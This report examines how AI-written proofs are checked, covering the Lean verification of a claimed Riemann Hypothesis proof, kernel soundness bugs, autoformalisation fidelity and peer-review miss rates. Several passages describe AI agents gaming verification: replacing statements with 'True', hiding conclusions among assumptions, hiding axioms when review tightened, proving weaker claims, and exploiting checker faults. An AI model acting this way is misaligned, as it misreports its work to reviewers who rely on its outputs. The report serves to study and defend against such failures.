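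**Compilation.** Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error. Compiling sends each file through the elaborator and then the kernel, so a run without errors means the kernel accepted every theorem. This requires a powerful computer. ITHome's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* gives a compilation time of about 21 hours on a powerful cloud machine. When Anthropic formalised Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines, Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory, and he refused to make any claim about the proof until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Dozens of people had reported compiling the Riemann proof successfully within about a day.

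**Axioms.** The code contains five main theorems. One is the Riemann Hypothesis, and the others include the same claim for Dirichlet L-functions, a family of functions related to the zeta function. Sutherland found that all five depend only on the three standard axioms. He also checked that neither Alpöge's code nor Mathlib declares any axioms of its own.

Alpöge proved a formal statement that others had written. It was already in Mathlib, as Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported more than a year before in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. The statement is that if the zeta function is zero at a complex number s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. It excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere.

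The code is 17 million lines long, so it's worth confirming that the final theorem still uses the original definitions. The Lean community wrote a separate file that states the theorem without proving it and imports only Mathlib. Two independent tools found that this statement matches the one in Alpöge's theorem. Sutherland also compared his copies of 8,322 compiled Mathlib files byte for byte with the official ones, in case someone had altered a definition there.

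**Independent checkers.** Lean can export a proof as a data file that lists every definition, theorem and term, and programs other than Lean can then check it. This guards against faults in Lean's own kernel. It also guards against malicious code, because compiling a Lean file can run programs that its author put there, whereas a data file isn't executed. Rocq faces this danger too. In a Rocq forum thread, *How can Coq accept an unsound proof if the kernel is correct?*, one contributor concedes that a user can corrupt Rocq's memory, after which its results can't be trusted.

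Two of these checkers, con-leche and con-ron, have formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided that set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics, is sound. The joint statement and Mint (2026) agree on which two, but ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* mistakenly names nanoda instead of con-ron. Nanoda is an independent kernel written in the programming language Rust, and it is useful because it is separate from Lean's.

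| Checker | Result on the full proof | Soundness proof |
|---|---|---|
| Lean's official kernel | Accepted all 175,187 files | None reported |
| nanoda | Accepted in 27 min 42 s on 80 threads | None reported |
| lean4lean | Accepted all 175,187 files | Unfinished in August 2026 |
| con-leche | Accepted in 3 min 15 s on 64 threads | Yes |
| con-ron | Accepted | Yes |

The log also records some problems. Five files exceeded lean4lean's default limit on computation steps and passed once Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche then accepted the proof. The joint statement lists Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported file by 21 November, but Sutherland's own runs of that kernel on the export were still going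 the next day. Someone else may have finished a run earlier. The official kernel had already accepted every file individually.

**Isolated rebuild.** All of these checkers read the exported file, so someone had to confirm that it came from the code Alpöge published. ENTER.CO reports that a rebuild on a machine with no network connection reproduced the 61.5-billion-byte file exactly. An error or tampering on one machine is therefore very unlikely to have produced the file.

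Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that a separate check at the University of Waterloo also found no errors. The check covered compilation, axioms, a replay through Lean's kernel and a run of nanoda.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic published a much shorter version, also written with Claude. It proves the same five theorems in about 76,000 lines, and some parts use entirely new arguments. Rubinstein's group ran it through six kernels, including con-leche, con-ron and two versions of Lean's own, and all six accepted it. The whole run took five hours. This is further evidence that the original does not depend on an obscure flaw in a checker, since that dependence would have had to survive the rewriting too.

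Mathematicians have faced proofs too big to referee before. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. According to Xataka, twelve referees spent four years on it and said they were 99% certain it was correct. Hales then led a project from 2003 to 2014 to have a computer check the proof. Most of the work in such a project goes into writing the formal proof, which for the Riemann Hypothesis was already done when the checking started.

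### Understanding, and the million dollars

The kernels have verified that the theorem follows from the axioms, but nobody can yet explain why it is true. ENTER.CO quotes Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, as saying that the formal proof is "exceedingly likely to be correct" but that no human understands it yet. Alpöge said he was presenting the argument before he had mastered much of the mathematics around it.

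People are working on this, with a lot of help from AI. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an online atlas of the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two better-understood steps. The estimate limits how far certain weighted sums over the primes can rise above their expected size, throughout ranges from Y to Y^(3/2) with Y arbitrarily large. A zero of the zeta function with real part above 1/2 would eventually push the sums over that limit, so there can't be one. The nontrivial zeros are symmetric about the line with real part 1/2, so none of them can have real part below 1/2 either.

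The project behind the atlas had Lean check the last two steps separately, with the estimate as an assumption. A mathematician can therefore study those steps without working through the rest. The estimate is the difficult part. Rubinstein's explanatory draft, which had reached 265 pages by 22 November, reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses but doesn't prove any of them outright. Sernau's shorter code may make the estimate easier to study, but ITHome notes that no mathematician had read that version through either.

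The Clay Mathematics Institute offers a million dollars for a solution to the Riemann hypothesis, and on 22 November its website still listed the problem as unsolved. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the solution has to appear in a qualifying publication, at least two years have to pass, and mathematicians around the world have to accept it. A kernel check may well persuade mathematicians, but under these rules it can't replace publication or shorten the wait.

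### When the checker is wrong

Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* gives two reasons why using one program to check another's output is not circular: Claude is a statistical system while a kernel follows fixed rules literally, and kernels exist in several programming languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to be in another. An episode in July 2026 cast some doubt on the second reason.

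According to the Collatz conjecture, any positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add one when it is odd. On 25 July Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" in Lean. Lean's kernel accepted it, and it contained no unfinished steps or suspicious axioms. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction, which showed that the error was in the kernel.

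de Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains what went wrong. De Moura created Lean and leads its development. The kernel failed to check the type of one component in a certain kind of recursive definition. He classes this as a programming mistake, since the logic that Lean implements was sound. The team had a fix ready one hour after Gopinathan's report.

The disproof had also passed a version of nanoda that was a week out of date. That version had an unrelated bug, a missing check on a name, which the current version had fixed. The old nanoda happened to accept the part of the disproof that Lean's kernel never examined. Kumar believes this was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of the nanoda bug. Lean4lean had the same fault as the official kernel because its author had ported that part of the code from the kernel.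 A second checker thus gives less protection if it shares code with the first or is out of date.

Afterwards the Lean team added a further check to the kernel and made nanoda a default part of its public verification service, with daily tracking of updates. The exploit became a permanent test in the Lean Kernel Arena, "nested-unused-param", where anyone can see how 19 programs handle it. Fifteen reject it, including the current official kernel, nanoda and lean4lean. The two that accept it are an old release of Lean and a program that, judging by its name, only reads the file. The other two give no verdict.

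De Moura rejected a proposal to restrict the programming features that had let the disproof's definition go straight to the kernel. He argues that an attacker has other ways around the elaborator, so the kernel has to be able to reject bad definitions by itself.

Daniel Selsam of OpenAI used an AI system specialised in cybersecurity to look for further mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several. The Lean team fixed them all, and nanoda would have caught every one. A search with Claude Opus 4.6 found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel.

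The security firm Trail of Bits found a different kind of fault while experimenting with GPT-5.6 for code review. Lean can evaluate an expression by following its logical definition or, much faster, by running compiled code. For one function that cuts pieces out of text, the two methods could give different answers. Any statement can be proved from such a contradiction, so the firm's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) presents a proof a few lines long that Lean marked as correct.

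The kernel was not at fault. Anyone who relies on a proof that uses compiled evaluation must trust Lean's compiler as well, and Lean records this as an extra axiom. Listing the proof's axioms would have shown a fourth one. The Lean team merged a fix for the underlying memory problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days.

This fault was still present in Lean 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. The axiom list, which takes a single command to check, shows that the proof's five theorems did not rely on the fault, since they depend only on the three standard axioms.

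### How low the miss rate is

Nobody has measured how often a kernel accepts wrong proofs by testing it on a large sample of them. The known kernel faults suggest that the rate depends heavily on where the wrong proofs come from.

The chance that a kernel fault lets an honest mistake through must be extremely low. According to de Moura, only code that builds definitions and sends them directly to the kernel could reach the July fault and the ones Selsam found. A mathematician who makes a slip in an ordinary proof doesn't do that, and the elaborator would have caught the bad definition that the July fault let through.

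The rate is harder to estimate for a producer that keeps trying until something passes. A kernel has the same faults every time it runs, so a producer that finds one can use it to prove any statement, true or false, until someone repairs it. The Collatz disproof attracted attention partly because the claim was surprising. The same trick in the proof of a dull, plausible lemma could have gone unnoticed for much longer.

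As in program repair, even a very low miss rate matters when most candidates are wrong, as most claimed solutions to famous problems are. If one in 1,000 claimed proofs were right and a kernel accepted one in 10,000 of the wrong ones, about 9% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the kernel accepted only one in a million of the wrong ones, about 0.1% would be. This is a good reason to check a proof of a result like the Riemann Hypothesis with several separate kernels, even though each is already very reliable.

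The remaining doubt about that proof is tiny. If it were false, current versions of separately developed kernels, two of which have soundness proofs, would have had to accept it wrongly, both before and after the rewrite. Its length is also slight evidence in its favour, since the known exploits are short and a proof built on a contradiction would not need 17 million lines. Xataka reports that Sutherland put the probability of anything being wrong at "approximately zero", which seems fair.

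Few other AI-generated proofs get this much scrutiny. Many now come with Lean code that nobody has systematically put through Buzzard's tests, including many of the manuscripts OpenAI released in October. Buzzard has no particular reason to expect failures among them. But until someone lists the axioms, compares the statement and runs an up-to-date second kernel, "checked in Lean" may mean only that the code compiled on its author's machine.

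## Whether the thing checked says what the author said

In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a faulty proof of a true statement, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is −1 or more, and asked it to write the argument in Lean. The proof factorises the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is wrong because at x = 0 the polynomial is 1 and the product is −1. It also relies on both factors being nonnegative, but x − 1 is negative whenever x is below 1. ChatGPT worked out the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and built a valid proof on it, which Lean accepted. Anyone who took this as a check of the written proof would have wrongly concluded that it was correct.

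*Autoformalisation* is the use of AI to translate ordinary mathematical text into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean. The word covers two different tasks. One is to find any valid Lean proof of a given theorem, perhaps with a written proof as a guide. The other is to translate the text so that every definition, statement and argument keeps its meaning. In the first task, which is easier, the AI revises its attempt until Lean accepts it, but nothing in this process compares the result with the original. If the written proof is wrong, the AI must depart from it to succeed.

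A formal version may also depart from a correct written proof. In another example from the same paper, the claim was that if A is a symmetric matrix, the diagonal entries of A² have a nonnegative sum. The written proof changed coordinates to make A diagonal. ChatGPT's Lean version instead used the fact that the sum equals the sum of the squares of all of A's entries. This proof is neater, but it doesn't check the written one.

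### OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and it is a famous open problem whether a smooth flow in three dimensions can break down, or "blow up", in finite time. OpenAI announced a proof that it can, and published a paper and Lean code. Bastounis and his co-authors compared two passages of the paper with the code.

One passage is an estimate for functions on a torus, which is a square with its opposite edges joined. Given a smooth function F whose average is zero, the task is to find a function φ whose rate of change in a fixed direction is F. The paper bounds φ and its derivatives up to order m using derivatives of F up to order m + 4. The closest Lean theorem needs derivatives of F up to order m + 5, which makes it a weaker result.

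The difference comes from how the two arguments add up an infinite series. Both write F as a sum of waves, each labelled by a pair of whole numbers k, and divide each wave's coefficient by a number that may be as small as a constant times 1/|k|. The powers of |k| then work out like this:

- with m + 4 derivatives of F under control, the coefficients shrink at least as fast as |k|^−(m+4);
- the division costs one power of |k|;
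- taking m derivatives of φ costs another m powers;
- this leaves terms of size |k|^−3.

In two dimensions such a series has a finite sum whenever the exponent is above 2, so four extra derivatives are enough. The Lean proof uses a series with exponent 4, so it needs a fifth derivative. The paper's version looks right, and the mismatch isn't evidence of an error in it. But Lean hasn't checked the estimate as printed, so a mathematician who wants to reuse it has to rely on the written argument.

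The other passage belongs to a proof that two solutions of the equations are the same. The paper bounds a term involving pressure by a measure of the size of the difference between the two velocities. The Lean bound also depends on how sharply that difference varies from place to place. The bounds differ because the paper cites a known theorem about operators called Riesz transforms, while the Lean proof uses an easier fact about them, which adds the extra term. Bastounis and colleagues find the two bounds hard to compare.

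They displayed GPT-6 Astra's analysis of each passage, which took the model about three minutes. They had told the model in their prompts that they were concerned about a mistranslation, which encourages a model to find one, so their manual checking is stronger evidence. They describe that checking as delicate and very time-consuming. Two passages from a paper of more than 120 pages can't show how common such mismatches are, and the group does not claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong.

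### What Lean's verdict settles

A reader of the Navier–Stokes paper might want to know any of three things:

- whether the theorem is true;
- whether the written proof is right;
- whether the formal statement matches the problem as posed.

If the formal statement matches the problem, passing Lean's check shows that the theorem is true, but not that the written proof is right. The mismatches above concern only the written proof, and Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct. In their comparison, they assume that the formal statement matches the problem.

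A human reader still has to check that the formal statement means what the author meant. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, calls the meaning of the statement the one thing a proof assistant can't guarantee. Lean will even accept a proof of a theorem whose conditions nothing satisfies, such as one stating that every natural number below zero is prime. A formal statement about fluids also has to define what counts as a smooth solution, among other things, so the reader has a lot to compare.

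Eigner and colleagues name the two standards. An artefact is *statement-faithful* if it establishes the author's claim with the same objects, conditions, numbers and conclusion. It is *argument-faithful* if it also follows the author's argument. ChatGPT's proof about the polynomial is statement-faithful but not argument-faithful. The five-derivative estimate isn't even statement-faithful to the lemma in the paper, though the final theorem may be.

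Someone who only needs the theorem can ignore the written proof. Mathematicians usually want the method too, because they hope to use it on other problems. For them, Bastounis and colleagues are right that the paper needs the same peer review as any other. In their abstract they go a little further and say that formal checking may offer no confidence in the written argument. It offers some, because any proof of a false theorem is wrong, and a Lean proof of the same statement shows that the theorem is not false.

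### Errors that come to light later

A mistranslated lemma often does less harm than a mistranslated theorem. Terence Tao's *A small cautionary tale with autoformalization* (2026) describes an inequality from a project on prime numbers. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had translated it into Lean, and AlphaProof, an AI system that searches for formal proofs, proved the translation very quickly. The inequality contained n^(3/2), but Lean treated 3/2 as division of natural numbers, which drops the remainder, so the exponent became 1. For n = 100, the expression equaled 100 instead of 1,000.

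Tao blamed himself for reviewing the translation too lightly because it had compiled and "looked" right. He points out that a person proving the lemma might have noticed it was suspiciously easy. He also expects that such an error would eventually surface when someone tried to use the lemma later in the project and found that it didn't fit. The final theorems only need to be stated correctly.

This argument works well for intermediate lemmas. The kernel checks that each lemma is strong enough for the later proofs that use it, so the five-derivative estimate must have been strong enough for whatever OpenAI's code built on it. The argument doesn't apply to the final statement or the definitions in it, because no later proof tests them.

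Bastounis and colleagues worry that a single mistranslated statement in Mathlib could invalidate everything built on it. That seems wrong for theorems, because a theorem with a misleading name has still been proved, and proofs that use it remain valid. A wrong definition is more serious, since every later result stated with it is about the wrong object, even if each proof is correct.

### Why no translator can always be right

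The same paper proves a limit on what any translator can do. In a hypothetical textbook, the author lists every polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients in ten unknowns, n and x₁ to x₉. The author picks one and defines n as the smallest natural number for which it has no solution in natural numbers x₁ to x₉. The author then sets r = 1/(n + 1) and remarks that (r + 1)² = r² + 2r + 1.

The algebra is trivial, but r exists only if the equation has no solution for some n. The equation x₁ + x₂ − n = 0 has a solution for every n: x₁ = n, x₂ = 0, and any values for the other unknowns. An obvious Lean translation still compiles, because Lean's function for the smallest element of a set of natural numbers returns 0 if the set is empty. This makes n equal to 0 and r equal to 1, and the identity holds for 1. Lean therefore accepts a statement about r even though r is undefined in the textbook.

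A faithful translator would have to find out whether some n leaves the equation without a solution. Deciding whether a single equation of this kind has a solution is already as hard as the halting problem in general, because a search through possible solutions may never end. Looking for n adds a second search that may also never end, and each step of it requires deciding whether one equation has a solution. Bastounis and colleagues prove that no program can decide whether such an n exists for every equation on the list, even with the help of a machine that answers every question about halting. They then construct definitions that require more and more nested searches, and the difficulty rises without limit. This is what they mean when they say informally that faithful autoformalisation is "harder than any computational problem".

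The theorem rules out a translator that, for every text, either produces a faithful translation or correctly reports that none exists. It permits one that sometimes answers "undecided", and such a translator could in principle avoid all mistranslation. The theorem also doesn't show how often translation fails on ordinary mathematics. In practice, a referee would ask that textbook's author to prove that n exists. A translator can request the same proof, and Lean can check it if the author supplies it.

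The theorem also does not explain the mismatches in the Navier–Stokes code. The paper's estimate is clear, and anyone who compares the two versions can see that one needs four extra derivatives and the other five. Those mismatches arose because the only test was whether Lean accepted the result. How far to distrust autoformalisation in practice therefore has to be measured.

### How often translations are wrong

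Early results were poor. In *Multilanguage diversity benefits autoformalization* (2024), researchers inspected 50 problems per model from each of two benchmarks. Specially trained models produced statements that needed little or no correction 29% to 31% of the time, compared with 0% for the model without that training.

In the largest recent attempt, *Formalizing Mathematics at Scale*, Rammal, Patel and colleagues at Meta (2026) ran teams of AI agents, mostly using Claude Opus 4.6, on 26 mathematics textbooks and sets of lecture notes. The agents spent about a week on each and wrote roughly 500,000 lines of Lean. The books contained 4,007 definitions, theorems and other statements to translate, and the researchers counted 2,855 (71.3%) as successfully formalised. The share ranged from 98.9% for an introduction to real analysis to 40.0% for a course on Lie groups.

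The system itself marked the remaining 28.7% of statements as unfinished or faulty, so that figure is not a miss rate. A user needs to know how many of the 2,855 are wrong. Three AI judges had scored each statement from 0 to 5, one for fidelity, one for proof integrity and one for code quality, and a statement passed if it got at least 3 from each. It could pass even if its proof relied on another of the book's statements that the agents had left unproved.

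Two groups have reviewed parts of the library and formed very different impressions. Rammal and colleagues asked professional mathematicians who know Lean to review the book on algebraic combinatorics, where the judges had passed 37 of 39 statements. The reviewers found most of it solid, but they rejected the last two results, which depended on two added axioms, and concluded that the hardest statements had not been formalized faithfully. Their notes also list a lemma that assumes an equation it should prove, a corollary with altered content, and a theorem that omits part of its subject, all of which also fail on a strict reading of fidelity.

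The other impression comes from a discussion among Lean users, which Bastounis and colleagues quote. Jack McCarthy looked at a book for which Meta claimed 56% and could not find one statement without a fatal error. The figure matches the book on the geometry of manifolds, where the judges passed 40 of 72 statements. If he is right, every statement in that book was wrong or missing, so the judges' miss rate there was at least 56%. Brian Nugent wrote that the results the system had proved in algebraic geometry were exactly those already in Mathlib. These are forum comments, not a systematic review, but they are specific enough for others to check.

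Both impressions could be accurate. Combinatorics mostly deals with finite objects, which are easy to define in Lean. A manifold, roughly a curved space of any dimension, takes far more groundwork to define. Rammal and colleagues report that when a foundational object such as a manifold was too hard to build, agents sometimes substituted an oversimplified definition, which spoiled many of the statements that depended on it. One bad definition can ruin most of a book while another book has almost no errors, so neither review gives a miss rate for the whole library. A random sample of statements from all 26 books, read by people who know both Lean and the subject, would be much better evidence.

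Some of the other failures look like attempts to get past the reviewers. Agents could replace a theorem's statement with "True", which is trivial to prove, or hide the conclusion among the assumptions. They could also prove something weaker, such as that two spaces have the same dimension when the book constructs an exact correspondence between them. When reviewing became stricter, the agents hid extra axioms in subtler ways. Meta's software checks for ten suspicious patterns, such as a proof that just returns one of its assumptions, though some of these patterns have legitimate uses. As with the coding agents, a miss rate measured on honest mistakes would understate how often such failures are missed.

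Departing from the text sometimes improves it. The combinatorics book states a theorem by Kronecker without a necessary condition, which the Lean version adds. The mathematicians confirmed that the original statement is false. It would require some positive power of (3 + 4i)/5 to equal 1, because that number has absolute value 1, but no positive power does. A strictly faithful translation would also have exposed the mistake, because it would have been impossible to prove. Readers of the book benefit from the correction only if somebody tells them about it.

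*From Lecture Notes to Lean* (2026), on formalising a probability textbook, describes a procedure that would help with this. The researchers tie each task to a passage of the book, review the Lean statement against that passage, and record the verdicts and later repairs. They require compilation, a controlled list of axioms and the absence of `sorry`, Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, but consider these checks insufficient.

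### Programs with proofs

The same gap affects software that has been proved correct. The proof shows only that the program meets its *specification*, an exact statement of what the program has to do.

A natural specification for a compression program is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. A proof of this covers every possible file, which testing cannot do. But a program that leaves every file unchanged also meets the specification, because the specification doesn't require compressed files to be smaller. This omission is easy to spot and fix.

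A less obvious omission is that the specification covers the decompressor only on files that the matching compressor produced. In use, a decompressor also receives damaged files and files that an attacker has designed to break it. It could crash on these or fill up the computer's memory and still satisfy the specification. Fuzzing is good at finding such faults, so it is still worth fuzzing the program around a proven compression algorithm.

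The proof may also cover only part of the product. Developers often prove the central algorithm correct but not the ordinary code that opens files, reads their headers and passes the contents along. The theorem still holds if that code has a bug, but a customer who bought "verified" software can fairly complain that they took the word to cover the whole product. Listing the functions and properties that the proof covers would prevent most of this disagreement.

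Even in the proved part of a piece of software, the compiled code that users run may not match the definition used in the proof. Trail of Bits found a fault of this kind in Lean. A program that used the affected function could have had a valid proof and still given a different answer from the one proved when it ran.

Proof has one large advantage over a test suite, which is that it lets human readers concentrate on the specification. The specification for a sorting function is two lines, but one for a web browser could be so long that it would need its own review.

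### A proposed audit

Eigner and colleagues developed a procedure for keeping what is checked faithful to what the author said. A person first states the claims and the conditions for accepting them. The system then freezes the list of claims before any tool runs, so that an AI can't replace a hard claim with an easier one unnoticed. Each tool works from the frozen wording and never from another tool's code, so that one misreading doesn't spread to all of them. If a sentence has two readings and only one may be true, the system checks both.

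An auditor, which may be an AI, then compares the finished artefacts with the frozen claims and the source. It doesn't rely on the reasoning of whoever built the artefacts. Two of its steps deal directly with the failures described above:

In **literal back-translation**, the auditor restates each artefact in plain words and compares the result with the claim. For the Navier–Stokes estimate, the words "five more derivatives" would reveal the mismatch. The method is less dependable for Tao's inequality, because an AI could easily read n^(3/2) back as "n to the power of three halves" and repeat Copilot's mistake. Eigner and his co-authors therefore treat back-translation only as a warning signal.

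In a **perturbation test**, the auditor changes one condition or number and runs the check again. If the check still passes when the change should have mattered, the artefact wasn't using that item. The polynomial at the start of this section is negative at x = −2, so the proof ought to fail if the auditor extends the claim to x ≥ −2. In Tao's inequality, changing 3/2 to 7/4 would make no difference, since Lean rounds both down to 1. That should make an auditor suspicious, although a correct inequality might also hold after the change if its bound isn't tight.

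There are also mechanical checks for extra axioms, missing proofs and default values such as the 0 that Lean returns for an empty set. The auditor logs every mismatch and proposes one of five verdicts: faithful, proof changed, statement changed, undecided or not proven. Applied to the examples in this section, the definitions would give roughly these results:

| Example | Verdict | Step most likely to reveal it |
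|---|---|---|
| Polynomial with a faulty written proof | Proof changed | Comparing the two arguments |
| Navier–Stokes estimate | Statement changed | Back-translation |
| The number r that doesn't exist | Statement changed | Check for default values |
| n^(3/2) treated as n | Statement changed | Perturbation test |

A person then reviews the readings the system chose and decides, for each mismatch, whether to try again, accept the artefact with a label, openly amend the claim, or stop and list the gaps. At the end, the same person accepts or rejects the verdicts. The procedure doesn't conflict with the theorem about translators because it allows "undecided" as a verdict.

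Eigner and colleagues have tried only the tool stage of this proposal, on two short claims. One was the maximum of x·e^(−x) described earlier, and the other was that 6 divides n³ − n for every natural number n. Lean and the Wolfram Language proved the second claim outright. MATLAB couldn't, so the agent's code split the numbers into six cases by their remainder on division by 6, and MATLAB verified each case. Only a comment in the code explained why six cases are enough, and the back-translation flagged this as a step that MATLAB had not checked. The researchers did not run the audit itself, so the perturbation tests and the five verdicts are still untested.

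They also acknowledge that a single AI writes the code for all the tools, the back-translations and the audit. If it misreads a claim, it may do so every time, and the results will then seem to agree. They suggest having a different model or a person repeat the audit on a sample. They have not measured how many mismatches the procedure finds or how much of a researcher's time it takes, and they recommend starting with test sets whose correct verdicts are already known.

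## Experts reading written arguments

Most written research has no test suite or proof checker to settle whether it is right. A journal editor sends the manuscript to a few experts on the subject, called referees or reviewers, who recommend accepting, revising or rejecting it. The main risk is that they miss an error.

### What a referee does

A referee rarely verifies every line. In mathematics, a referee usually starts by asking whether the main theorem agrees with cases that people already understand and whether it would imply something false. If the same argument would also prove a false statement, it must contain a mistake, even if the referee can't yet say where. The referee then finds the step that overcomes the main difficulty and works through it carefully. Referees check routine calculations more quickly, and often don't check theorems cited from other papers at all.

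The author's record affects how much the referee takes on trust. A referee is more likely to accept an unexplained "clearly" from someone who has published good work in the area for twenty years than from a stranger. The referee can also ask the author, through the editor, to explain a step. In laboratory science, referees have to take even more on trust, because they never see the experiment. The overview *Peer Review* gives the example of two fraudulent stem-cell papers by Hwang Woo-suk, which the journal *Science* published.

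These shortcuts keep the work manageable. The meta-analysis *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* reports that in one trial at the *British Medical Journal* (BMJ), reviewers spent an average of 109 minutes on a manuscript, or 117 minutes if they had been trained. That is enough time to read a medical paper carefully but not to redo its analysis.

### How many planted errors reviewers find

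Researchers can measure how often reviewers miss errors by planting some in a paper. Schroter and colleagues did this with BMJ reviewers in a study published in 2008. According to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*, the journal removed the authors' names from three reports of randomised trials, which assign patients to treatments by chance, and added nine major errors to each. It invited 607 reviewers to take part.

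*Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of academic publishing, reports that each paper also contained five minor errors and that 418 to 522 reviewers examined each one. On average, reviewers found between 2.58 and about 3 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper, and so missed roughly 70% of them.

The miss rate m for whole papers differs somewhat from this figure, because a reviewer who finds three serious errors out of nine can still recommend rejection. If a reviewer had an independent 30% chance of spotting each error, they would find at least one of the nine about 96% of the time. But a paper with a single serious error would get past that reviewer 70% of the time. The weak check in this report's opening example had the same miss rate, and it reduced the share of wrong outputs only from 20% to about 16%.

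Reviewers also differ in how many errors they find. For the paper with the lowest average, the standard deviation was 1.9 errors, whereas it would be about 1.4 if all reviewers were equally good and found errors independently. Some reviewers are evidently much better than others, or try harder, so an editor would benefit from knowing who they are.

It is difficult to predict who will be a good reviewer. For *The Relationship of Previous Training and Experience of Journal Peer Reviewers*, Callaham and Tercier (2007) surveyed 306 experienced reviewers for a specialty journal about their background and compared the answers with editors' ratings of 2,856 reviews they had written over four years. According to the summary in *Peer Review*, no type of formal training or experience predicted who would review well.

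Training reviewers hasn't clearly helped either. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* pooled four randomised trials of training, feedback and mentoring, with 616 reviewers in all, and found no effect on the quality of their reports. The evidence is weak, though, because the trials' results varied considerably and high dropout rates could have biased them. Both this analysis and Callaham and Tercier's study also relied on ratings of the written report, which could be well organised and courteous and still miss an important error.

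Reviewers do poorly at finding naturally occurring faults as well as planted ones. *Four Proposals to Help Improve the Medical Research Literature* cites a study in which reviewers identified only a fifth of the reporting deficiencies in a group of randomised trials. These deficiencies are omissions, such as not explaining how patients were assigned to treatments, so a checklist should help. One trial suggested that adding a review based on reporting guidelines improved papers slightly, but the result was not conclusive.

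All these figures come from medical journals. Mathematics and engineering may have no comparably good measurements, and the 70% shouldn't be applied to them. A mathematical referee may spend weeks on a paper and, unlike a medical reviewer, can in principle check the whole argument from the text alone.

Referees in mathematics can miss serious errors. In *Computer-assisted Proof Under Audit*, Zheng (2026) examined a proof in analysis that was published in *Communications in Mathematical Physics* in 2025 and relies on exact calculations by a MATLAB program. Zheng found 11 defects that affect the proof and gave exact counterexamples to several bounds in the code. The journal version corrected none of the defects in the earlier preprint. The published calculation doesn't establish the theorem, though the theorem may still be true and Zheng plans to publish a corrected proof.

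A referee who read only the paper could not have found the faults in the program. Zheng compared the formulas with the code and wrote scripts to test them, with help from GPT-5.6 Sol. That is much more work than journals normally ask of volunteer referees.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

The 722 manuscripts that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, grouped into 372 families, are the largest case so far of AI-written arguments awaiting readers. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* explains that a family can contain a main result, its consequences and alternative proofs. OpenAI's model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each published result took, on average, about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. About 42% of the main results have Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA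 entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026).

OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day after releasing 722. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. OpenAI revised fourteen others. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) lists the changes as repaired proofs, corrected claims, clearer assumptions and a fix to one outdated citation.

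According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, none of the three withdrawn manuscripts had a Lean proof. That is unsurprising, because Lean's kernel would have rejected a formal version of the argument with the wrong sign. A human reader can easily miss a misplaced minus sign in a long calculation, especially when the conclusion looks reasonable.

Accounts differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports OpenAI's claim that it found the problems in an internal audit. Infobae cites *Scientific American* as saying that experts detected the error. Both could be true if a reader's comment prompted the audit. If OpenAI found the error unaided within a day of publication, a slightly longer audit beforehand would have kept it out of the release.

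The reported number of withdrawals was still three on 29 November, which leaves 719 manuscripts. Infobae cites *The Conversation* as saying that some of the corrected manuscripts had also contained faults that invalidated their conclusions. The three withdrawals make up 0.4% of the release, and the seventeen affected manuscripts make up 2.4%. Without a full audit, these percentages are minimums for the share of manuscripts with faults that somebody thought worth fixing.

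thezvi argues that OpenAI's own verification must be good, because many mathematicians would love to find a mistake and would have found far more by now if there were many. This is a fair argument for the most famous results. For the rest, it depends on how many people have actually read the proofs. Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts close to his own field and thought only seven were relevant, as Infobae reports. Another number theorist, Álvaro Lozano-Robledo, found it overwhelming just to go through the list of abstracts, which runs to about 40 pages. Few reported errors may partly mean few readers.

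The number of published results that are wrong also depends on how many attempts failed. According to thezvi, the prompt included the instruction "the intention is that you should resolve it and present a full solution". If the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for every problem it failed to solve, and OpenAI's screening missed 1% of these, about 37 of the 372 published families would be wrong, or one in ten. The real number could be far lower, since the model may often have reported failure, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell.

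This is a good reason to support Andrew Sutherland of MIT, who has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model failed to solve. He says this is how open science works, and it would also help readers judge how far to trust the successes. If the model usually identified its own failures, readers could be more confident in the proofs it presented as finished.

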